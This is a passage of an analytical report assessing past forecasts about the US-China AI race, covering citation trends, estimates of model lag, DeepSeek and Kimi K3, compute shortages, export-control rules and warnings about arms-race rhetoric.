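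A company that distils still needs a capable model of its own to start from, and compute to train it. Distillation probably saved the Chinese companies time and money, but the agencies' claim that it is the core of their strategy goes beyond the published evidence. If American companies block most of the copying and Chinese models fall further behind over the next year, that claim will look stronger.

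### How the forecasts have fared

| Forecast | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A company at level 3 could not stop a serious attempt by a leading state (Nevo and colleagues). | None | Cannot be scored |
| Laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China (Aschenbrenner). | June 2026 | Cannot be scored |
| The leading American company would reach level 3 (*AI 2027*). | Mid-2026 | Partly borne out |
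| China would steal the weights of the leading American model (*AI 2027*). | February 2027 | Not yet due |

Aschenbrenner was right that security was poor, if the 2026 reviews are accurate. He also predicted that China would obtain key breakthroughs from American laboratories, but nobody has shown that it obtained one in the two years after he wrote. He never defined which breakthroughs would count, and a successful theft of ideas would be even harder to detect than a theft of weights. Ding's case does not support the forecast, because Ding had finished copying files more than a year before it was made.

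*AI 2027* gets only partial credit for its security forecast because the reviews rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 and came several months after the date in the scenario.

Kokotajlo and colleagues' forecast of stolen weights may be hard to score, because in their story the company notices the theft almost at once but is not described as announcing it to the public. If no theft has been reported by March 2027, the natural verdict will be "not borne out", though one could have happened in secret. A confirmed theft later in 2027 would make the forecast partly right, with the event and the actor correct but the date wrong.

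## Claims in the late 2010s that China would overtake the United States

In the late 2010s, prominent people in technology and government expected China to overtake the United States in AI. They pointed to the Chinese government's ambitions, China's huge number of internet users and its growing research output. Several years later, American officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models.

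### China's 2017 plan and Schmidt's timetable

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a plan for AI with goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. An English version, DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), appeared less than two weeks later. That November Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, summarized the plan at a conference on AI and security. His summary, transcribed in CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), was much bolder than the plan itself.

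| Year | Goals in the Chinese plan | Schmidt's summary |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | China's AI is in step with advanced levels elsewhere. The core industry exceeds 150 billion yuan. | "they will have caught up" |
| 2025 | China makes major breakthroughs in basic theory, and some technologies and applications lead the world. The core industry exceeds 400 billion yuan. | "they will be better than us" |
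| 2030 | China's theories, technologies and applications lead the world, and China is the main centre of AI innovation. The core industry exceeds 1 trillion yuan. | "they will dominate the industries of AI" |

The biggest difference is in the goal for 2025, which was to lead the world in "some technologies and applications". A country can do that while trailing in most of the field. The State Council also conceded that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few leading researchers.

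Schmidt's own forecast was more cautious. Asked by an audience member about the next five years, he said he assumed the American lead would last that long and that the two countries would then "possibly" be at the same level. He found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then. But Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) presented his summary of the plan as his own prediction, and the 2025 date became associated with him.

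Schmidt's five years ended in November 2022, the month OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The United States had kept its lead, as he assumed. China had caught up in research papers but not in the most capable models, so his forecast was partly right. The forecast in the headline did not come true, since American companies still had the best models at the end of 2025.

### Lee's argument, premise by premise

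Kai-Fu Lee made the fullest case for a Chinese lead in *AI Superpowers* and in *The Four Waves of A.I.* (2018), an essay adapted from the book. His argument has four steps.

1. Deep learning, in which a large network finds patterns in data, was the field's only true breakthrough in 60 years. AI had since moved "from the era of discovery to the era of implementation".
2. Applying a known technique takes determined companies and many competent engineers, while brilliant scientists matter less.
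3. A network improves as it learns from more data, so data matters most.
4. Chinese companies had more data, because China had more internet users and they did more of their daily business by phone. Fierce competition at home had also made Chinese entrepreneurs tougher.

Lee compared AI with electricity, which became valuable as people learned to use it for lighting, cooking and running trains. A country could benefit enormously from electricity without having discovered it.

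Lee's first premise failed within a few years. He thought that there was no known way to engineer reasoning, common sense or the ability to work across different fields, and that they would take dozens of big breakthroughs. But the transformer already existed when he wrote, and by 2020 GPT-3 could translate, summarize and answer questions without separate training for each task.

Lee's conditional forecast allowed for this possibility, since he thought the United States would probably lead after another such breakthrough. Language models count as one by his own standard, because he considered general abilities beyond the reach of existing methods. On this reading, the conditional forecast was correct. But it does little to support the main argument, because the case for China then holds only until the next breakthrough.

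Lee was right about competition. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who spent decades working in China, writes that Chinese developers fight each other for survival far more than they coordinate against the United States. He adds that neither government knew much about what DeepSeek was doing before it became famous in January 2025. Graylin wants looser export controls and more cooperation, so he has a reason to play down the state's role, but the rapid turnover among China's leading developers supports his account.

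### Why more users did not produce better language models

The data argument fitted the AI of 2018 well. Companies mostly trained networks on labelled examples, such as a loan application marked "repaid" or "defaulted". Lee pointed out that internet users label data for free, because every purchase or skipped video shows a company something about what people want. A company with twice as many users collected about twice as many labels that its rivals could not get.

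A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word in ordinary text. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answer, and any company can collect most of it from the public web. Records of a billion people's phone payments do little to help a model write a legal brief. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and DeepSeek's V3 trained on close to that many. Chinese and American developers could therefore get similar amounts of text.

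Once text was widely available, computing power became the scarcer resource, because a developer with more of it could train a larger model on more text. Lee did not include computing power among his four ingredients of an AI superpower, which a passage quoted by SuperSummary lists as data, entrepreneurs, scientists and supportive government policy. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, and finds that American models take more compute to train than Chinese ones. The compute comparison is partly guesswork, since American companies have stopped reporting how much they use for training. Export controls have added to China's disadvantage since 2022.

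Data still matters where companies can keep it to themselves. Graylin judges that video generators from the Chinese companies Kuaishou and ByteDance clearly outperform those from OpenAI and Google. Both Chinese companies run huge video apps, and data from these may have helped, although Google owns YouTube. The argument could also regain force for language models if developers run out of high-quality human text, which Epoch AI projections cited by Stanford HAI expect to happen between 2026 and 2032. Private data would then be worth more, unless AI-written text proved a good enough substitute.

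### Lee's estimates for four kinds of AI

In *AI Superpowers*, Lee divided AI into four "waves", estimated how China and the United States compared in each at the time, and predicted how they would compare five years later.

- Internet AI learns what users like from their behaviour and recommends products or videos.
- Business AI finds patterns in company records, for example to decide who should get a loan.
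- Perception AI recognizes faces, speech and objects.
- Autonomous AI controls machines that move, such as cars, drones and robots.

| Kind of AI | US–China balance in 2018 | Lee's estimate for 2023 | Who he expected to be ahead | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 50–50 | 40–60 | China | Partly borne out |
| Business | 90–10 | 70–30 | United States | Borne out |
| Perception | 40–60 | 20–80 | China | Borne out |
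| Autonomous | 90–10 | 50–50 | Neither | Borne out |

The verdicts cover only who was ahead in 2023, because Lee never explained what the percentages were shares of. Nobody can check whether the split in perception AI was 20–80 or 35–65.

In internet AI, TikTok's recommendations were so successful that Meta and Google built their own short-video services, but American companies still dominated search and social media in most of the world. American companies kept their lead in business software, and it is not clear that the lead shrank. China was ahead in face recognition and its use by the police. In autonomous AI, companies in both countries were running driverless taxis by 2023, and the Chinese company DJI dominated the market for small drones.

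This is a good record for five-year forecasts, even allowing for the generous scoring. Lee's larger mistake was choosing four categories that left out chatbots and other language models, which were attracting most of the money and attention in AI by 2023. His broader claim that China would overtake the United States within a decade does not come due until 2028.

### What the sceptics saw

Jeffrey Ding, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Deciphering China's AI Dream* in March 2018, six months before Lee's book. He compared the two countries on four drivers of AI progress: hardware, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial AI industry. He estimated each country's share of the world total for each driver, then averaged the four shares to get an index of national potential. The United States scored 33 out of 100 and China 17.

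In Ding's index, China was ahead only in data, which he measured by the number of mobile phone users. Lee agreed that China had more data but thought it outweighed almost everything else, whereas it made up a quarter of Ding's index. Ding had no strong reason to weight all four drivers equally, and the number of phone users is a crude measure of useful data. But he was right to include hardware, which was China's weakest area and soon became much more important.

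The index measured potential in 2018 and made no dated prediction, so it cannot be scored as a forecast. But it was a better guide to the next few years than the bolder claims about China, because it separated what China had in abundance from what it lacked.

Other sceptics doubted the quality of Chinese research. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites a 2017 McKinsey report that placed China behind both the United States and Britain in fundamental AI research. It also cites Chinese researchers who complained in 2021 that their country still lacked "truly original ideas and breakthrough technologies". That criticism has become less convincing since American developers began studying the methods in DeepSeek's papers.

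### Highly cited papers

The most precise forecast of the period came from the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute. *China May Overtake US in AI Research* (Cady and Etzioni, 2019) analysed more than two million AI papers. China had published more AI papers than the United States every year since 2006, long before the State Council's plan. Cady and Etzioni asked when China would also lead in papers that other researchers considered important.

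One analysis ranked each year's AI papers by citations and calculated each country's share of the most-cited ones. In 2018 the United States had 29% of the top 10% and China had 26.5%. The analysis then fitted straight lines to the previous five years and extended them. It projected that China would pass the United States in the top 50% of papers in 2019, in the top 10% in 2020 and in the top 1% in 2025.

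This method assumes that both trends continue unchanged. Cady and Etzioni also had to guess where papers came from, partly by treating every web address ending in ".com" or ".edu" as American. They thought their results might understate China's rise, because new papers take years to collect citations.

China overtook the United States in highly cited AI papers by the projected dates or earlier. A count by Nikkei and the publisher Elsevier, reported in KrASIA's *China trounces US in AI research output and quality*, found that China took the lead in the top 10% of most-cited papers in 2019. CSET found the two countries level in the top 5% that year. *China publishes 1% more of most-cited scientific papers on AI than others* (Shukla, 2023) reported that by 2022 China had twice as many papers as the United States in the top 1%. These counts use different databases and definitions of AI, but they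 show the same trend.

American research still leads among the most-cited AI papers. Stanford HAI tracks the 100 most-cited from each year, which in 2024 were about one in every 2,600 AI papers.

| Year of publication | Papers with US authors | Papers with Chinese authors |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64 | 33 |
| 2022 | 58 | 34 |
| 2023 | 50 | 34 |
| 2024 | 46 | 41 |

A paper with authors in both countries counts for both. Until 2023 the gap narrowed almost entirely because the American number fell. That may be partly because leading American companies publish less. Industry contributed 17 of the top 100 papers in 2021 and six in 2024, although it produced more than 90% of notable new models in 2025. Citation counts therefore miss a growing part of the most advanced work.

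Citation counts also reflect attention within a country's own research community, and China's is very large. CSET found that highly cited Chinese papers got 35% of their citations from outside China, and that American papers had more international influence. The two communities also overlap. In 2019, 24% of each country's highly cited papers had authors from both countries.

Even the share of all papers depends on the method. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) reports that China wrote nearly 36% of the world's AI papers in 2025, while Stanford HAI put its share at 17.8% in 2024. Both used the OpenAlex database, but Stanford HAI's total included papers whose country is unknown. Those made up 39% of the total, and without them China's share would be about 29%. In 2021 the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked how the ratio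 of Chinese to American papers in the top 1% would change over three years, but it cancelled the question four months later because the dataset was no longer available.

### Talent, factories and surveillance

Estimates of AI talent differ because they count different people. Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025) reported that China had 30,000 AI researchers, far more than its nearest rivals. Stanford HAI counts software developers as well as researchers, and finds more AI talent in the United States than anywhere else.

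Many of the people in the American total grew up in China. Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites studies of top AI papers that found researchers originally from China contributed at least as much to American output as researchers from the United States. In 2017, Schmidt said it was "crazy" to keep talented foreigners out. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has since fallen by 89%, including a drop of 80% in the last year alone. If this continues, China could gain on the United States in talent without attracting anyone back.

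China has a much clearer lead in industrial robots. It installed 295,000 in a year, compared with 34,200 in the United States, according to The Next Web (2026), and Graylin puts its share of the world's installations at 54%. This fits Lee's view that China would excel at putting technology to use. But China has far more factories to equip, and many industrial robots repeat fixed movements without using AI. A count of robots that use AI, or a measure of how much AI has raised factories' output, would be better evidence.

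Even American officials accepted that China was ahead in surveillance. In October 2021 the US Army's chief information officer, Raj Iyer, insisted that America had the best AI technology, but said China did "a really good job" of using AI to control people (Breaking Defense, 2021). CSET found that an unusually large share of China's top papers were on computer vision and its uses in surveillance and industry, the kind of AI that Lee wrote about. It found that American researchers were stronger in transformers and other new methods of deep learning, the kind that produced ChatGPT.

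### Chaillan's claim that the contest was over

Iyer was answering Nicolas Chaillan, the US Air Force's first chief software officer, who had resigned in September 2021. Chaillan told the Financial Times that the United States had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years" and called the outcome "already a done deal". DW's *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says* (2021) was typical of the headlines that followed.

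Chaillan denied having said that the United States had lost. In a tweet reproduced by The Western Journal, he wrote that he had meant it would lose within 15 years unless it woke up, although he also insisted that China already led in AI and cyber capabilities. His explanation is hard to reconcile with "already a done deal", but he similarly told The Washington Times (2021) that "we have not lost the war but we need to wake up".

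He complained that the Pentagon commissioned reports when it should have been delivering software, spent too much of its AI budget on ethics, and got too little help from technology companies. He said the government took one to five years to make software changes that a company like SpaceX could make in a day. These reasons had little to do with who could build the best models, and all of them could be true while American companies stayed ahead of Chinese ones.

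Chaillan's claim that China already led in AI did not hold for general-purpose models, since OpenAI released ChatGPT a year later and GPT-4 a few months after that. His claim about military AI cannot be assessed, because he said it rested partly on classified information. It is too early to judge his warning about the next 15 years, which applies only if the United States fails to change course. A US government commission on AI similarly warned in 2021 that China could take the lead within a decade "if current trends do not change".

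### Verdicts by indicator

| Indicator | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | China would be better than the United States by 2025 (headlines about Schmidt). | Not borne out |
| Papers | China would lead in the top 10% by 2020 and the top 1% by 2025 (Cady and Etzioni). | Borne out |
| Talent | China would have several world-leading centres for training AI researchers by 2030 (Chinese plan). | Not yet due |
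| Robotics and industrial use | Factories and other industries would use AI widely by 2025 (Chinese plan). | Partly borne out |
| Surveillance | China would be well ahead in perception AI by 2023 (Lee). | Borne out |

The State Council's broader goals for 2020 and 2025 were partly met. In 2020 China was level with the best in computer vision and highly cited papers, but had no language model to match GPT-3. By 2025 it led the world in some applications, as planned, and had the strongest open-weight models. It is less clear whether it had met the goal of "major breakthroughs in basic theories", which is vague enough to be interpreted either way.

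The 2030 goal could be just as hard to judge unless one country leads in both the number of papers and the quality of its best models. By number of papers, China is arguably already the world's main centre of AI innovation, but the United States still has the best models.

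## Forecasts that China would stay far behind

After ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, many people went from predicting that China would overtake the United States to predicting that it could not keep up. They had good reasons, including China's shortage of advanced chips. They were right that American companies would stay ahead, but they overestimated the gap, which is now a matter of months.

### Claims from 2022 to 2024

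*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that some experts in late 2022 estimated the United States was three years or more ahead of China. In June 2023 Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding published "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess" in *Foreign Affairs* to answer the objection that regulating American AI would hand the lead to China. Chinese researchers had told them that China's language models were at least two or three years behind. The article compares Chinese developers to a cyclist in the slipstream of faster riders, who can keep up with less effort but will slow down if the leaders do.

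Business leaders gave similar figures. In April 2024 Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, estimated that Chinese companies were about two years behind. A month later Eric Schmidt said the United States was probably two or three years ahead. He changed his mind that November, before DeepSeek became famous, and said he had expected the chip restrictions to hold China back more.

People worried about AI risk made some of the boldest claims. They often wanted American companies to slow down, so they had to explain why China would not then race ahead. In 2023 Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, said there was no appreciable risk from non-Western countries. A writer on LessWrong argued that China lacked the resources to compete to build AGI and had no interest in doing so. The essayist Gwern Branwen thought Chinese researchers were excellent at following up other people's breakthroughs,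 but that nobody in China would spend a billion dollars on training one model without explicit support from the top of government.

In 2025 a critic collected these and other statements and accused the people who had made them of refusing to admit they had been wrong. Several people replied that most of the statements were not bad predictions. The journalist Garrison Lovely supplied the rest of a passage of his that the critic had cut short. He had written that a 793-page report by a US commission contained no evidence for a commissioner's claim that China was racing towards AGI, and had added that he was not asserting the opposite. Leahy answered that he had been describing the situation two years earlier, when only American companies were driving the race. Others pointed out that DeepSeek had followed American models without surpassing them, as Gwern's view implied. But Lovely conceded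 that Gwern's claim about a lack of interest and investment had not held up as well.

The replies are right that the collection mixed up different claims. A country can build excellent models without racing towards AGI, so evidence that it builds them does not prove that it is racing. The replies are less convincing as a defence of those who said that China lacked the resources to compete at all.

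### What each reason implied about the lag

The shortage of chips implied a long lag that would probably grow. In October 2022 the United States banned the sale of its best AI chips to China, along with equipment for making such chips. Suppose that the compute used for the largest models grows by a factor of $g$ each year, and that Chinese developers always have $R$ times less than American ones. They then reach any given amount of compute later by

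$$\frac{\ln R}{\ln g} \text{ years}.$$

If $g = 5$ and $R = 10$, the lag is 17 months. If the deficit doubles to a factor of 20, the lag increases to 22 months. This calculation assumes that compute alone determines how good a model is. A developer that has better training methods or can learn from a rival's model will lag by less.

Censorship was a reason to expect delayed product launches more than a permanent technical handicap. In April 2023 the Chinese government proposed requiring developers to guarantee that their training data was accurate, which would have been almost impossible for a language model. The final rules that August were milder, but developers still had to prevent politically forbidden answers. Chinese chatbots avoid many political topics but have still become good at mathematics and programming.

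China's habit of following implied that it would stay behind, but not necessarily by much. A follower knows which approaches work and can skip the failed experiments. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that the real gap between China and the United States was between originality and imitation, not the one or two years people usually mentioned. He also said the chip ban was a bigger problem for his company than money.

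### DeepSeek changes opinion

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, only four months after OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1. R1 and o1 scored almost the same in DeepSeek's published results, which the State of AI Report lists.

| Test | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Harder school mathematics (MATH-500) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
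| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 49.2% | 48.9% |

Opinion changed within days. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value because investors feared that developers would need fewer of its chips. They were reacting largely to a reported training cost of $5.6 million, which they compared with the billions American companies were spending.

That comparison was misleading because the figure covered only V3's final training run. DeepSeek had multiplied the GPU-hours for that run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek later put the additional cost of training R1 at $294,000. A fair comparison would be with the cost of one American training run. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that month that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that V3 was close to American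 models seven to ten months older. By his account, DeepSeek's savings were roughly what one would expect given how quickly training was becoming cheaper for everyone.

Amodei runs a competitor, but even his estimate was much shorter than the two or three years that others had given the previous spring. DeepSeek had therefore disproved the idea that Chinese companies were years behind. It had not shown that export controls were useless, because V3 was trained on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules and which the United States did not ban until October 2023.

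### Kimi K3 and a lead measured in weeks

The next shock was Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of building web pages. It also reported that American officials had taken comfort in estimates that the US led by 6 to 12 months. Chow wrote that the lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks.

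Kimi K3 was much less impressive at hacking. For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers gave it 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It never ran code of its choice on the target, whereas the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

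In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) looked more closely at Moonshot's own results. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Fable 5 on only 12. The tests did not cover hacking, biology or very long documents, and included little serious mathematics. Kimi K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model on a set of difficult mathematics problems for which Moonshot had not reported results.

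Kimi K3 therefore added evidence that a Chinese company could reach the frontier in particular skills, especially programming, but it did not show that China had caught up overall.

### Estimates of the lag

Epoch AI has the longest consistent data series on the gap between American and Chinese models. On its capability index, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

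CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, found on 1 May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. It had earlier found that DeepSeek's 2025 models and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking were also behind.

| Date of estimate | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Experts mentioned by Chow | 3 years or more |
| June 2023 | Toner, Xiao and Ding | At least 2 to 3 years |
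| April 2024 | Tsai | About 2 years |
| May 2024 | Schmidt | 2 to 3 years |
| January 2025 | Amodei | 7 to 10 months |
| December 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months (average since 2023) |
| May 2026 | CAISI | 8 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | 1.5 or 5 months, depending on the index |
| December 2026 | Raschka | 3 months |

(Raschka compares open models with closed ones, but the best open model is Chinese and the best closed one is American.)

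The table makes China's progress look faster than it was. The estimates up to 2024 were impressions, while most later ones come from test scores. On Epoch AI's index, the lag has stayed below two years since 2023, so the early estimates were probably too high even then. Since 2025 the measured lag has varied by a few months, with no clear trend.

### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of the gap depend most on the choice of tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI arrived at a gap of eight months by adding tests that DeepSeek had not reported, two of which were not public.

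| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97% | 100% |
| Translating software into another programming language (PortBench, not public) | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

To combine such results, CAISI gives each model $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$. It assumes that the model succeeds with probability

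$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}},$$

and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the observed results. On the resulting scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of completing, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI followed good practice by choosing its tests before seeing the results. But it gives equal weight to five fields, and two of them, hacking and abstract reasoning, had only one test each in this evaluation. Those two tests therefore made up two fifths of the score, and DeepSeek's model did badly on both. CAISI also works for a government that wants to show that America is ahead, and outsiders cannot repeat its private tests. These problems don't show that the eight-month estimate is wrong, but a different reasonable weighting would change it.

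Critics of public tests think the shorter estimates make Chinese models look better than they are. gleech argues that such models may do worse on tasks they have not seen, and cites Yi, a Chinese model whose score fell on new questions. However, research published by SPAR (2026) found that developers' own figures were about five percentage points higher than independent ones, and that this gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies. Selective reporting explains DeepSeek's figures better than false reporting does, since CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on the science questions.

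SPAR also found that the measured gap varied almost fivefold depending on the metric. For example, scaling01 put Kimi K3 about 1.5 months behind on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, which gives a lot of weight to programming and using software tools. Based on an estimate of its score on Epoch AI's broader index, Kimi K3 was about five months behind.

Gaps given in percentages are even harder to interpret. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's 6% figure for June, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% in October. When scores approach 100%, even a large difference in ability produces a small difference in score. On the science questions above, DeepSeek's model scored only six points below GPT-5.5 but made two and a half times as many mistakes.

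Counting models before their release can change the measured lag by months. In Epoch AI's data, a Qwen3 model that Alibaba released in July 2025 scored 145.3, and the first American model to score higher was OpenAI's o3, with 146.8. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so the lag is seven months counting from the announcement and three counting from the release. Epoch AI seems to count from the announcement, since its shortest lag is four months. The released version of o3 differed from the announced one, so the true lag is somewhere in between.

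Distillation also makes the number ambiguous. If Chinese companies copy some of their models' abilities from American models, the lag measures how quickly they can copy as well as invent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3's weakness at hacking fits the accusation of distillation. One possible reason is that American companies block many hacking requests, which leaves less to copy. But a company that concentrated on programming would produce similar scores without distillation.

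*“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that policymakers should ask what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. Chinese developers would keep advancing with their own chips, talent and data, but would lose some of what they get from American models. Toner, Xiao and Ding made this slipstream argument in 2023. If China is three months behind, it could catch up soon after an American pause, or it could slow down too.

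### How the older forecasts have fared

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| China was two or three years behind and would stay there (a common reading of estimates from 2022 to 2024). | Not borne out | The lag has been well under a year for most of the time since. |
| Chinese developers would follow American ones (Toner, Xiao and Ding). | Borne out | American companies still have the best general models. |
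| China had neither the resources nor any interest in competing (the LessWrong writer). | Not borne out | Several Chinese companies compete close to the frontier, and DeepSeek says it is trying to build AGI. |
| China would follow well but invest little (Gwern). | Partly borne out | Chinese companies followed well and invested heavily. |
| Non-Western countries posed no appreciable risk (Leahy). | Cannot be scored | He gave neither a date nor a definition of appreciable risk. |

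### China's shortage of compute

China is much further behind in compute than in models. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) examines a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then worked out how many chips that power would support. They estimate that the site has about 113,000 Huawei chips in operation, equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s (90% range 36,000 to 141,000). That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with a range of roughly 3% to 12%. They expect the Huawei site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

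Chinese AI developers are short of chips. Somala and Bye (2026) forecast in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about 4% as much compute as Nvidia and is unlikely to catch up by 2030. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented, so developers prefer Western chips when they can get them. Chinese companies also have less money to spend. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone.

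By the formula above, a tenfold deficit should put China about 17 months behind, yet most recent estimates are between three and eight months. Efficient methods, distillation and compute outside China probably each explain part of the difference. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reported an estimate that Chinese companies' access to foreign data centres would amount to 1 million H100s in 2026, about 12 times the capacity of Huawei's site, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

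### Export controls and the rules of November 2026

American policy has loosened as well as tightened. After the bans of 2022 and 2023, the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, which the Trump administration abandoned that May. In December 2025 Trump decided to allow sales to China of the H200, Nvidia's second-best type of chip. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy, but that Chinese companies had ordered few. He thought this was because China wanted to develop its own chips, where he said it was "probably many years behind".

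The rules that took effect on 19 November 2026 are aimed at rented compute. Until then, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could legally use the same chip in Malaysia. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), said the new rule would stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions in this way. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the main changes:

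- Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. This applies anywhere in the world.
- The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that US regulators use for chips. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one.
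- Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above this threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

A limit of 760 chips is tiny compared with the tens of thousands that developers use to train a frontier model. If the government enforces the rule, Chinese companies will lose most of their legal access to large foreign clusters, and the forecast of 2.8 million rented H100s will be wrong. The rule will be hard to enforce because it depends on what an exporter knows, and customers can use intermediaries to hide their identities.

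Nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without export controls, so it is impossible to judge whether the controls have worked so far. Supporters can point to China's shortage of compute and Chinese executives' complaints about it. Critics can point out that the controls have not produced a lead of years and gave Chinese companies a reason to become more efficient and buy from Huawei. The new rules will provide better evidence. If they cut off most rented compute and China's lag does not grow over the next two years, the case for controls will look much weaker.

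### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible outcomes. In one, the United States tightens export controls, stops most distillation and speeds up the use of AI in democracies. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones in 2028, and the lead is growing. In the other, the government does not act and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

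Anthropic argues that a lead in compute produces a lead in methods, because companies with more chips can run more experiments and use better models to help with the research. Anthropic would gain from the policies it recommends, so its forecast deserves some suspicion. The forecast is also inconsistent about the bad outcome, because Anthropic warns in the introduction that Chinese companies might overtake America, but in the scenario itself they are slightly behind, roughly where they are now.

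Both scenarios are conditional forecasts and are not yet due. The November rules meet part of the condition for a long lead, but the permission to sell H200s counts against it. If the government carries out Anthropic's whole programme and the lag is still six months at the end of 2028, the forecast of a long lead will have failed. The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, suggests more modestly that restrictions on chips, rented compute and distillation will together extend the lead to nine months, from between three and six.

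Sentinel's forecast about Epoch AI's general index is easier to judge. The forecasters gave a 73% chance, with a range of 65% to 80%, that a Chinese model will reach 160, the level of Claude Fable 5, by March 2027. scaling01 estimated Kimi K3's score at 155.5 in July and Moonshot's rate of improvement at 13.8 points a year. At that rate Moonshot would reach 160 around mid-November 2026. The slower trend for Chinese models as a whole pointed to 161 in early March 2027.

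Kimi K3.1 Pro has since overtaken Fable 5 on the index that Raschka uses, so Sentinel's forecast looks likely to come true. But Kimi K3 did much better on a similar index than on Epoch AI's, so the verdict remains "not yet due". Even if a Chinese model reaches 160 on time, American companies will have newer models by then. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so a Chinese model that matched it in March 2027 would be nine months behind.

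## Warnings that talk of an arms race would create one

Estimates of how far China lags behind the United States in AI assume that the two countries are racing. Since 2017, critics have warned that talk of a race could start one, or make an existing rivalry more dangerous. If the critics are right, some forecasts about the race have contributed to it.

### The early warnings

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, separated three dangers that people often run together.

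- Race talk is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it discourages careful debate about AI and may persuade governments to start.
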